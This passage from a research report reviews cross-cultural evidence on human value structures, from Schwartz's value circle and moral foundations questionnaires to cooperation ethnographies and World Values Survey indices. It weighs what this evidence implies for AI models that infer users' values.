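| Openness and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours | −0.41 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.41 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours | 0.09 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours | 0.08 |

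Opposite values have the lowest correlations, as the theory predicts, but two of the four neighbouring pairs also conflict fairly strongly. If we take 1 − r as the distance between two values, the six correlations place the four values roughly at the corners of a rectangle measuring 0.9 by 1.4. Its short sides join conservation to self-transcendence and openness to self-enhancement, so the main division is between social and personal values, and the circle looks more like an ellipse.

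The negative correlations are partly a product of centring. If k scores each have variance σ² and must add up to zero, then 0 = kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ², so their average correlation r̄ is −1/(k − 1). For four scores that is −0.33, and the six correlations in the table average −0.32. Only the differences between the pairs are therefore informative. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, almost all the correlations became positive, even those between opposites, though their order stayed similar. People who care about tradition may well care about freedom too, and the conflict arises when they have to give one of them priority.

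In richer countries, neighbouring values were more independent of each other. For instance, self-transcendence conflicted less with openness and was less closely tied to conservation. National income alone explained up to 40 per cent of the differences between countries in these correlations. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people who worry about survival concentrate on protecting themselves, and that prosperity lets them pursue a wider range of goals. However, among countries with the same income, those with more schooling showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers had not expected. Careless or confused answers in poorer countries are unlikely to explain the link with income, because random error would make the correlations for neighbouring pairs more alike, and they differ more in poorer countries.

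A relational target for the whole world could include the two main oppositions, because they appeared in all 376 samples and did not weaken with income. The correlation between conservation and self-transcendence ranged from −0.45 to 0.55, so the target could not treat that relation as fixed. An assistant that learned a positive correlation in one country might infer that a user who respects tradition also puts other people first, and that inference could be wrong for most users in another country.

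### Whether the circle exists within a person

An assistant usually serves one person at a time, and correlations across a population may not describe how any one person's values fit together. If the circle also describes individuals, each person should rate one value highest and rate the others lower the further they are from it around the circle.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz tested this in 2017 with an *unfolding* model, which places people and values on the same map, with each person nearest to the values she rates highest. They used a representative sample of 2,261 British residents and four smaller samples, of 69 to 327 people, from Britain, the United States and Iran. According to Rudnev and colleagues, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz concluded that the circle organises the priorities of almost every individual. Rudnev and colleagues also summarise a less favourable study by Gollan and Witte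 (2014), in which the circle fitted more than 70 per cent of European respondents quite well but fitted less well in southern and eastern Europe.

The unfolding result also has two limitations. First, the model fits one map to a whole sample, so it tests whether people can be placed on a common circle. Ten ratings per person are too few to show what map each person would produce alone. Second, the result depends on centring. When Borg and Bardi used raw ratings from the sample of 69 students, the two-dimensional map showed no circle. The circle reappeared after they added a third dimension, which mostly reflected how highly each person rated values in general. Borg and Bardi argue that this general level may matter too, since in the European data people with higher average ratings more often felt that their lives had a direction (r = 0.22).

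Differences between individuals may also help explain the effect of income. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016) sorted Europeans into five groups by their value priorities. Four groups, with about 80 per cent of the people, differed in how they weighed social values against personal ones. The fifth gave high importance to both openness and self-transcendence. It was more common in richer countries and absent from some poorer ones.

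### Whether the questionnaire builds in the circle

Psychologists wrote these questionnaires to measure the values in Schwartz's theory, so the circle might come from the questions. The results depend on which questionnaire researchers use. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite an analysis of 53 samples of teachers who took the older Schwartz Value Survey, in which the average match with the common map was 0.525. With the revised questionnaire, the figure for the same ten values was 0.953. They conclude that the revised questionnaire is better, which may be true, but researchers who kept revising questions until the theory fitted would see the same improvement. With the shortest common version, the 21 questions in the European Social Survey, researchers could separate only seven of the ten values, according to Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian)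 measurement invariance test* (2014).

Some choices in the analysis also favour a circle. When Borg and Bardi forced the ten values onto a perfect circle in the European data, centring the ratings reduced stress, a measure of misfit, from 0.101 to 0.045. When the mapping program failed to run for a group, Schwartz and Cieciuch started it from a perfect circle, which could steer it towards that solution. They also report that humility, one of the new values, appeared between conservation and self-transcendence, as they expected. But the theory includes humility to express a motive between those two, and the three questions about it gave reliable scores in only 4 of the 49 groups.

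Still, the questions don't guarantee the result, as the mismatches in Ghana and the Philippines show. They also don't easily explain why religiosity, which isn't one of the ten values, follows the predicted wave even in the raw ratings.

The circle might instead come from the meanings of the words. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to judge how similar values are in meaning, rather than how important they are. The maps broadly matched Schwartz's. They support his theory if people see values as similar because the same actions serve them. But people who rate similar words similarly would also produce a circle, whether or not the values conflict in their lives. This would also explain the similar arrangement that researchers have found inside language models, which learn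 from text.

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied values through stories instead of questionnaires. They gave readers in 14 language groups summaries of 14 novels and asked for the moral of each story, which produced 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392, then labelled every moral with whichever of Schwartz's ten values it expressed. In GPT-4o's labels, 35.9 per cent of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 2.6 per cent of the model-written ones. In Gemini's, the figures were 4.8 per cent and almost zero. The share of human morals outside Schwartz's scheme therefore differs more than sevenfold between the two models, and no people checked the labels. In both sets of labels, though, a far larger share of human than model-written morals fell outside the scheme. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because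 they looked too much like AI output, which may have widened the gap.

A moral can also fall outside the ten values without being evidence of an eleventh. One Dutch-speaking reader wrote "Fate always finds you", which doesn't recommend any goal. The models' morals were more explicit and kept to popular values. GPT-4o labelled 44.9 per cent of its own morals and 17.3 per cent of the human ones as containing security, while power was rarer in the models' morals than in people's. A model could therefore reproduce Schwartz's circle well and still leave out much of what people take from a story.

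## Moral foundations and cooperation data: what is shared, the values or their arrangement

Schwartz's questionnaires ask people what matters in their lives. In two other lines of work, researchers have looked for what people's views of right and wrong have in common. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, includes the claim that moral concerns fall into two clusters, which is about how they are arranged. The claim of morality-as-cooperation, from anthropology, is about content: every society approves of the same seven kinds of behaviour.

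### Five foundations in two clusters

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that cultures build very different moralities on a few intuitions available to people everywhere. The original five concern care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity of body and spirit. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rule among Brahmins in India that a son must not eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Westerners see nothing wrong with either act. The theory treats the rule as one local expression of purity, a concern that other cultures attach to other practices.

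Care and fairness protect individuals, so the theory's founders call them *individualising* foundations. Loyalty, authority and purity are the *binding* foundations, which hold groups together. If people's answers follow this division, someone who scores high on loyalty should usually score high on authority and purity too, but her loyalty score should predict her care and fairness scores much less well.

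The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six per foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. The other half ask for agreement with statements, such as that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, who use human answers as a yardstick for language models, report these correlations among 1,282 Norwegians:

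| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| Authority | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| Purity | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The four correlations inside the clusters run from 0.61 to 0.67, and the six between them from 0.08 to 0.37. The clusters are even tighter than they look, because six questions measure a foundation imprecisely and imprecision weakens correlations. A standard correction uses the reliability of each score, here Cronbach's alpha:

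corrected r = r / √(α₁ × α₂)

Care and fairness have alphas of 0.62 and 0.64, and correcting for this unreliability raises their correlation from 0.61 to 0.97. The corrected correlation between loyalty and authority is 0.96, while no pair from different clusters exceeds 0.56. Alpha tends to understate reliability, so the corrected figures are probably somewhat too high. Even so, these answers distinguish two broad concerns much more clearly than they distinguish five.

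All ten correlations are positive, so the table doesn't show which foundations conflict. Norwegians who score high on authority tend, if anything, to score slightly higher on care as well, but this doesn't show what they would do if a superior ordered something cruel.

### Whether the clusters appear in other countries

The questionnaire has often done badly outside the populations for which psychologists wrote it. Atari and colleagues cite a test by Iurino and Saucier (2020), who gave a 20-question version to students in 27 countries and tried to fit the five foundations country by country. In each of the first nine countries, the model estimated at least one correlation between two foundations above 1, which is impossible. This can happen when the answers barely distinguish two foundations, like care and fairness in Norway. Iurino and Saucier then let some questions count towards different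 or additional foundations. The revised model ran in six of the next nine countries but in only two of the last nine. The original five foundations therefore failed even configural invariance, the weakest level of measurement invariance. This may be partly because the short version has only four questions per foundation.

In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) had reached a more favourable result with a short version of the questionnaire in 30 societies. The five factors appeared both in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and in the rest. But the loadings differed between the two groups, so the questionnaire lacked metric invariance, which is needed to compare relations. Atari and colleagues also object to the two-way split, because societies differ from Western ones by degree.

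The individualising and binding clusters may be more robust than the five foundations. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) analysed answers from 11,496 people and found that no existing model fitted adequately. Their own model kept care and fairness but split the three binding foundations into five, for instance by separating loyalty to clan from loyalty to country. These seven foundations still grouped into the same two clusters. The model also needed a general factor, which may reflect some people's tendency to agree with any questionnaire item.

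*Foundations of morality in Iran* (Atari, Graham and Dehghani, 2020) compared Iranian and American answers and found that even the clusters did not appear in Iran. The questionnaire failed every level of measurement invariance testing. In the American data, care and fairness were linked to each other but not to the other three foundations, whereas in Iran all five were densely connected. Interviews also pointed to a set of values called *Qeirat*, which concern protecting one's family, partner and country. The questionnaire doesn't cover these values, so comparing only the five foundations would miss every relation that involves Qeirat.

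### A better questionnaire and a less regular arrangement

Atari and colleagues tried to fix these problems with a new questionnaire. They replaced the fairness foundation with *equality*, the concern that everyone should get the same, and *proportionality*, the concern that people should get what they have earned. The new statements include one that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income and another that harder workers should end up with more money. Someone answering the old fairness questions might have either idea in mind.

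They narrowed 116 candidate questions to 50 using samples from five countries. They then gave those 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other populations, about 205 in each, and dropped 14 more. The remaining 36 questions produced the same six factors in all 19 populations, a property called configural invariance. This result looks somewhat better than it should, because the same answers helped decide which questions stayed. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, have registered a plan for a separate test on about 1,200 people.

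To test the stricter levels of invariance, Atari and colleagues used the alignment method, which tolerates some differences between groups and looks for a solution with few large ones. Noticeable differences appeared in none of the loadings for five foundations and in 2.6 per cent of those for purity. Intercepts differed more often, but only purity, at 39.5 per cent, exceeded the 25 per cent that the method's developers consider acceptable. The new questionnaire is therefore good enough to compare relations across these populations, at least approximately, and to compare average scores on everything except purity.

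Those relations varied between countries. The correlation between equality and proportionality averaged 0.21 but ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. If an assistant learned from Emirati data that people who favour equality also favour rewarding merit, it would be wrong about Belgians.

Atari and colleagues also drew a network for each population, with each foundation as a point and a line between any two that remain related after accounting for the other four. An algorithm then groups foundations that are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest. In an American sample of 515 people, it put care and equality in one group and the other four foundations in another. Proportionality, one half of the old idea of fairness, was therefore grouped with the binding foundations even in the United States.

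In 16 of the 19 other populations, the algorithm found only one group of foundations. Ireland and New Zealand had the same two groups as the United States. Peru also had two groups, but one contained equality and purity and the other contained the remaining four foundations. Atari and colleagues conclude that the division into individualising and binding foundations may not be universal.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. With about 205 people per population, some networks could have changed from one group to two by chance. Also, agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises the score for a foundation. If some people agree with nearly everything and others with very little, all six scores will rise and fall together, and the two clusters could merge even if they exist in people's moral thinking. Zakharin and Bates needed a general factor, which suggests that this is a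 real possibility.

The networks did share one feature in 14 of the 19 populations: authority had the strongest total connections to other foundations. But four statements written for other foundations, including one that the human body should be treated like a temple, loaded most heavily on the authority factor, so some of authority's connections may come from these statements. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) notes that everyone who took part was educated enough to complete an online survey, which may also make the populations look more alike than they are.

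### Seven kinds of cooperation

Morality-as-cooperation starts from game theory, specifically situations in which everyone can gain by cooperating. According to the theory, people face several recurring problems of this kind and come to regard the solutions as morally good. For example, two people who want the same field can avoid a fight by dividing it or by respecting whoever had it first, so the theory predicts that people will consider fairness and property rights moral.

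In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for seven such behaviours in descriptions of 60 societies by anthropologists and other observers. They chose societies from six regions of the world to limit the number that share a history. They collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms, and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the behaviours as good or bad.

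| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that it is good, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

Of 962 such judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a sign that the thief feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk present respect for property as good, so the evidence as a whole did not count against any of the seven cooperative behaviors in any society.

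*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies through a computer search of ethnographies for words associated with each behaviour. It again found most of the seven behaviours in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people obtained their food. The results agreed with the earlier hand-coding, which makes it less likely that the coders' expectations produced the pattern. However, the texts came from the same archive of ethnographies, and counting words does not reliably distinguish a society that admires bravery from one that has fought many wars.

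### What "found in every society" leaves open

No behaviour had supporting evidence in all 60 societies. Of the 420 combinations of seven behaviours and 60 societies, Curry and colleagues found evidence for 264 and no relevant moral judgment for the other 156. These gaps probably overstate the real differences, because societies with more text in the archive also had evidence for more of the seven behaviours (r = 0.43). If an ethnographer doesn't mention how people divide a disputed field, that isn't evidence that they divide it unfairly.

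The gaps in the data still limit the conclusion. If a share p of all societies rejected a behaviour, a random sample of n societies would include none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For property, which has data from 54 societies, this probability falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 5 per cent. For the division of disputed resources, which has data from only nine, it does so only once p exceeds about 28 per cent. The coding for disputed resources was also the least certain. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, had counted general sharing as fairness and agreed poorly with the other two until they discussed the cases.

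Broad categories make universal approval easier to find. Curry and colleagues' category of reciprocity includes both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving somebody who apologises. A society that demanded revenge and one that demanded forgiveness would both count as approving of reciprocity, though they would give opposite advice to a man whose brother had been killed. The reciprocity they share is then a role in social life that different practices can fill.

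This freedom also makes the theory hard to refute. In comments published with the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban offered the Indian prohibition on killing cows as a moral rule unrelated to cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that people may see cows as family, as a mark of group identity, as deserving gratitude or as a sign of wealth. Any of these may be right, but someone who can choose among four cooperative roles after hearing about a custom will almost always find one that fits, which is a milder form of Newman's problem.

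The list of seven also omits some of what societies moralise. Another commentator, the psychologist Paul Bloom, gave the examples of sex, the treatment of corpses and punching a stranger in the face. Curry and colleagues think cooperation may explain these too, though they accept that they have not yet shown this for all of morality.

The data are least informative about what happens when two of the seven behaviours conflict. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly it approved or how far it would sacrifice the others for it. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. The philosopher David Wong, also commenting on the study, gave an example from within one tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held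 that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both could sincerely approve of helping family and respecting property. Similarly, persons A and B, who rank care, fairness, loyalty and authority in exactly opposite orders, might each consider all four good.

Researchers can find shared priorities if they ask about conflicts directly. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The same qualitative pattern of preferences appeared in every country, though its strength varied considerably. Shared priorities like these are more useful than shared values alone, but the study found them for only one unusual type of choice.

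### Content is better supported than the two clusters

Comparing the 60 societies with the questionnaires isn't quite fair, because "people approve of this" is a much weaker claim than a table of correlations. The data from Atari and colleagues allow a closer comparison, since the averages and the correlations come from the same people's answers to the same questions. Care had the highest or second-highest average of the six foundations in 17 of the 19 populations, and either equality or purity had the lowest in all of them. Only Ireland and New Zealand had the two groups found in the United States. Part of the agreement about priorities comes from the wording, because it is easier to agree that one should comfort people in distress than that everyone should earn the same. Still, average agreement with these statements followed a similar order in very different countries, while the relations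 among the answers differed.

The evidence here therefore supports shared content better than it supports the division into individualising and binding concerns. A developer who built that division into an assistant as a fact about human morality would be relying on a pattern that is clear in Norway and the United States but doubtful in most other places. It would be safer to assume that users approve of helping their families and respecting property. These assumptions could also anchor a relational target, though they wouldn't rule out a mapping that reverses the order of several admired things.

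This evidence does not count against every kind of shared arrangement. The networks show which concerns the same people tend to hold, whereas the Harts and the Moyas agree about which values conflict. The ethnographies offer a little evidence about such conflicts. Besides the Chuuk case, Curry and colleagues came across 18 examples of conflict between two of the seven behaviours, nine of them between helping one's family and helping one's group. But 18 examples, found while looking for something else, are far too few to show whether the same values conflict everywhere.

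## What the World Values Survey shows about how opinions hang together

The World Values Survey covers many more topics than Schwartz's and Haidt's questionnaires, so researchers can use it to study how opinions about religion, sex, politics and work go together in whole populations. But its best-known findings are about differences between countries, while an assistant talks to individual people.

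The survey began in 1981, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart led it for decades. National teams interview samples of adults, usually at least a thousand per country, in waves several years apart. The latest complete wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and about 100 countries have taken part at some point. For some questions, people give a rating, such as how far abortion, divorce or homosexuality can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For others, they agree or disagree with a statement, pick the qualities that children should learn at home, or choose the most important goals for their country. They also report on their own lives, including how happy they are.

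### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Inglehart and Christian Welzel, another political scientist, used ten measures from the survey to place countries on a map. The table lists the answers that move a country towards one end of each axis.

| Traditional, as opposed to secular-rational | Survival, as opposed to self-expression |
|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Economic and physical security should come before free speech and a greater say for citizens |
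| Children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination | I am not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
| I am very proud of my nationality | I have not signed a petition and never would |
| People should respect authority more | You need to be very careful in dealing with people |

The first axis mainly reflects how large a role religion plays in a society. The second separates societies where people worry most about security from those where they care more about personal freedom, tolerance and taking part in politics.

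To build the map, a researcher takes each country's average on each measure, puts the averages on a common scale and runs a factor analysis on the resulting table, which has one row per country. As *World Value Survey Data* explains, a country's position consists of its two factor scores. Each score is a weighted sum,

F_c = Σ_k w_k z_kc

where z_kc is country c's standardised average on measure k, and w_k is the weight of that measure on the axis. A country whose people mostly call God very important and abortion unjustifiable will therefore land near the traditional end, almost regardless of how much they trust one another.

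Factor analysis does not determine which way the axes point. If Λ is the table of loadings and R is any rotation, then (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, so the rotated axes reproduce the correlations equally well. Inglehart and Welzel used a *varimax* rotation, which makes the squared loadings on each axis as uneven as possible, so that each measure loads mostly on one axis and the axes are easier to name.

The pattern among the countries is fairly stable. The two axes account for more than 70 per cent of the differences between countries on the ten measures. According to *Exploring the Unknown*, two such dimensions also explained over half of the differences on a longer list of more than twenty variables. Researchers found the dimensions in data from 1990–91 and again in data from 1995–98, which included 23 additional countries. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) goes further and claims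 that "human belief systems boil down to these two major dimensions". The factor analysis supports this claim for national averages, but not for the belief systems of individuals.

### Countries and the people in them

Suppose three people in each of three countries rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable divorce is and how important it is to give citizens more say. Each cell gives the two ratings in that order.

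| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Q | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| R | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

The three averages have a correlation of +1, but within every country the correlation is −1. Putting all nine people into one sample still gives a correlation of +0.8, even though the relation is negative in every country. Differences between countries contribute +54 to the sum of products and differences within countries contribute −6, and the total of 48 is divided by the sum of squares, 60. An assistant that relied on the map might learn that a user in country Q accepts divorce more readily than her neighbours and wrongly infer that she is also keener than they are for citizens to have more say, when she is less keen.

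The real gap between the two levels can also be large. Welzel later combined twelve of the survey's questions into an index of *emancipative values*, which measures how strongly people want everyone to have control over their own lives. It has four components of three questions each: autonomy (the qualities people want in children), choice (abortion, divorce and homosexuality), equality (between men and women) and voice (free speech and a say in decisions). Welzel and Inglehart reported that choice and voice correlate at 0.62 among countries but only at 0.22 among individuals. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in voice that choice accounts for, which is 38 per cent among countries and 5 per cent among individuals.

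Welzel and Inglehart explain the gap by saying that individuals' answers contain random errors, which cancel out in a national average. In Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, the objection is that some errors affect a whole country and do not cancel out. For question j in country g, the average answer is

ȳ_jg = η̄_jg + u_jg

where η̄_jg is the average of people's real opinions and u_jg is an error that everyone in the country shares, perhaps from a poor translation or a local habit of choosing extreme answers. If such errors push several questions in the same direction, the averages will correlate more strongly than the opinions do.

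Sokolov simulated 100,000 people whose two opinions correlated at about 0.25, and assigned them at random to 100 countries. Adding correlated errors at the country level raised the correlation between the national averages to 0.55. Shared errors could therefore produce the whole gap between the individual and national correlations, but the simulation doesn't show that they did. Because the assignment was random, the simulated countries hardly differed in their real opinions. Their true averages had a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the added errors. Real countries differ much more than that. Using real data from 58 countries, Sokolov also corrected the scores on choice and compared them with people's willingness to fight for their country. The correlation weakened only from −0.50 to −0.44.

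The gap may also not need correcting. Economic growth and a country's history could make its people more accepting of divorce and more supportive of free speech, even if the two opinions are only weakly related among individuals. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart argue that patterns among countries "exist in their own right", and that an index can be useful for comparing countries even if its parts are unrelated among individuals.

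### Whether the index measures the same thing everywhere

Researchers disagree about whether these indices can be used across countries at all. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the map's two dimensions and Welzel's newer indices on data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded in 2016 that the values are mostly not comparable, except among a few rich Western societies. However, as Sokolov notes, they tested emancipative values in only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and in three of those four they used only one country.

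Sokolov therefore tested all ten zones, and the index failed even configural invariance, the weakest level. In every zone, at least one question had a loading below 0.3, statistically insignificant or negative. In five zones, Sokolov had to drop the question about free speech before the model would run. Part of the problem is that people answer the questions on autonomy and voice by choosing priorities from a list, and ordinary factor analysis does not suit such answers. But the equality questions, which are ordinary agree-or-disagree statements, failed too. Only choice was comparable, and only under the more tolerant Bayesian test.

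Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, replied that many of these failures are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 50 per cent of a country's people say yes to one question and 90 per cent say yes to another. Even if everyone who says yes to the first also says yes to the second, the correlation is only

(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9) / √(0.25 × 0.09) = 0.33

In a country where half the people say yes to each question, the correlation could reach 1. The opinions might therefore seem to be related differently in the two countries when the only difference is how popular one of the opinions is.

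Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that researchers have factor models for this kind of data. These models assume that opinions vary continuously and that a person says yes once their opinion passes a threshold, which is lower for the more popular answer. In the example, such a model would recover a correlation of 1. Sokolov had already used a model of this kind for the failed test of the whole index, so the limits of the scale are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But if 99 per cent of a sample give the same answer, researchers can learn little from any model about which opinions go with the other answer.

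In Sokolov's data, people's views on homosexuality were only weakly connected to their views on abortion and divorce in several mostly Muslim countries, including Pakistan, Jordan and Morocco. Sokolov suggests that this is because Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances, so people may not see the three as one kind of freedom. A researcher who wants to compare averages has to work around such a difference, but a developer with a relational target needs to know about it. However, this part of the analysis treated the ten-point ratings as continuous, although in most countries the answers either cluster at 1 or have several peaks. Welzel objects that if almost everyone in a country chooses 1, the connection will look weak whatever people think. Social pressure could have the same effect, since people who privately accept homosexuality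 may also answer 1.

The other half of the dispute is about what makes an index valid. Welzel and Inglehart say theirs is *formative*, meaning that its components define it. A decathlon score, for example, adds up ten events whether or not good sprinters also throw well. The alternative is a *reflective* index, which treats the answers as effects of a single factor. The components of a formative index need not correlate with each other, and Welzel and Inglehart judge theirs by how well it predicts other things. They report that their value measures explain 60 to 80 per cent of the differences among some 100 countries in economic development, cultural legacies and the performance of institutions.

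Meuleman and colleagues object that this test assumes what it is supposed to establish, because comparing countries' scores with anything else already requires the scores to be comparable. In a simulation in *The mismeasure of comparability*, when people in different countries answered the same question differently despite having the same opinion, the correlation with an outside variable could become too strong or too weak, depending on whether the bias ran in the same direction as the real differences or against them. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, accept that the standard invariance test can mislead if researchers apply it too narrowly, but they reject outside correlations as sufficient proof. Welzel's side defended its position in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023).

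An index that predicts well can also hide the relations among the values it combines. Sokolov simulated three values that correlated with one another at 0.6. Two of them raised an outcome, and the third lowered it when the others were held constant. An index that added up the answers still predicted the outcome well, with a standardised effect of 0.45, but that result did not reveal that one value had the opposite effect from the other two.

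Sokolov has since accepted that a formative index is sometimes reasonable. *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys* (Sokolov, 2021) examined what people in 60 countries consider essential to democracy. Three liberal answers (free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women) correlated with each other similarly enough for researchers to compare relations across countries, after an allowance for one question, but three authoritarian answers did not. Someone who thinks the army should take over from an incompetent government needn't also think religious authorities should interpret the laws.

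If Sokolov and Meuleman are right, a developer should not build an assistant to assume that emancipative values have the same structure everywhere. Sexual freedoms and liberal ideas of democracy would be better candidates for a shared structure, and the developer would have to estimate all other relations separately in each country. If Welzel is right, the failed tests do not show that people in different countries understand the questions differently, and the index remains a good tool for comparing societies. But Welzel defends the index by giving up the claim that its parts go together within a person, and an assistant would rely on that claim. Neither argument supports using the index to guess one of a user's opinions from another.

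Sokolov points out that a high score on the index also means a country's answers are close to the ideal of a liberal and equal society. Steering an AI towards high scores would therefore steer it towards those particular values. The arithmetic of closed scales also matters when comparing whole correlation tables, whether between two countries or between people and a language model.

### Several structures in one country

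Averaging over a country can also hide differences in how its people connect their opinions. If support for redistribution and support for abortion rights correlate at 0.6 in one half of the population and at −0.6 in the other, and the halves are otherwise alike, the national correlation is zero even though the two opinions are related in both halves.

The sociologist Amir Goldberg developed *relational class analysis* in 2011 to find such groups. The method compares people by the pattern of differences among their answers. With every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, let Δ_i(k, l) be person i's answer to question k minus the answer to question l. For two people i and j and K questions, Goldberg defines their *relationality* as

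R_ij = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ_{k<l} λ_kl (1 − | |Δ_i(k, l)| − |Δ_j(k, l)| |)

The part in brackets is 1 when the two people put the same distance between questions k and l. The sign λ_kl is −1 if their differences run in opposite directions and +1 otherwise. Suppose that three people give these levels of support:

| | Redistribution | Abortion rights | Military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
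| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Third person | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first two people are on opposite sides of every question, but their differences match exactly in size, so R is −1. The first and third agree completely about redistribution, but their R is (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)/3, or −0.07. Goldberg ignores the sign of R, so the first two count as a perfect match, while the first and third count as having almost nothing in common. The method then discards links that could easily be due to chance and divides the remaining network into groups whose members are more strongly linked to one another than to outsiders.

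A reversed ranking was a problem in the comparison of persons A and B, but Goldberg's method is meant to count opposite patterns of opinion as a match. A committed liberal and a committed conservative may both understand politics as a contest between two packages of opinions, while disagreeing about which package is right. Goldberg first applied the method to Americans' musical tastes in the 1993 General Social Survey and found three groups, each with its own way of relating genres to one another.

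In 2014, Delia Baldassarri and Goldberg studied political opinions using American election surveys from 1984 to 2004, and again found three groups. *Ideologues* held liberal views on both economic and moral questions, or conservative views on both. Among *alternatives*, people with liberal economic views tended to have conservative moral ones, and vice versa. Among *agnostics*, opinions on different issues were only weakly related. An assistant that had learned the ideologues' structure would misread an alternative voter if it inferred her view of abortion from her view of taxes.

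The method sorts people by their patterns of answers, so it partly creates the clear patterns within the groups. The relationship between group membership and income, education and religiosity is better evidence for the groups. The number of groups is less certain. In 2017, the sociologist Andrei Boutyline replaced Goldberg's measure with an ordinary correlation between two people's answers, which was more accurate in simulations, and found four groups in the musical data instead of three. It would be safer for an assistant to learn from a user how her opinions are related than to assign her to one of three types.

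### Searching for causes

Correlations do not show what would happen to one opinion if another changed. Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, looked for causes in 85,851 responses to 37 questions from the 2017–2022 wave. Their model explains the answers by a few hidden variables that influence one another:

p_e(Z) = Π_m p_e(Z_m | parents of Z_m)

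Here Z_m is a hidden variable, its parents are the variables that directly affect it, and e is a country. The model assumes that all countries share one set of causal relations, though each country may depart from a few of them. This assumption determines the direction of the arrows, and Garg and colleagues say that the causal graph would be arbitrary without it.

The model had no information about which topics the questions belonged to. With three hidden variables, it found one that reflected economic hardship, another that reflected age and marital status, and a third that Garg and colleagues call cultural conservatism, which covers religion, work ethic and men's place in the workplace. They think the first and third resemble the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Hardship and demographics both influenced conservatism, but the strength of their influence varied substantially between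 countries. In the United States, people were less conservative than the model's baseline at every level of hardship and in every demographic group. In Taiwan, the difference from the baseline depended on people's circumstances.

Only one of the three variables is a value, so this graph shows how people's circumstances may shape their values rather than how one value affects another. The model also assumes measurement invariance across countries, which Sokolov's tests call into question. On artificial data with known answers, it was wrong in about 26 per cent of cases about whether a particular causal relation had changed in a particular setting.

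Garg and colleagues also analysed a survey of American political opinion and found mostly a single division between the two parties. Their model let the causal relations differ between regions and between urban and rural areas, but not between people in the same place. It would therefore have to use the same relations to describe Baldassarri and Goldberg's ideologues and alternatives, who may be neighbours.

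## Translating moral concepts between languages and traditions

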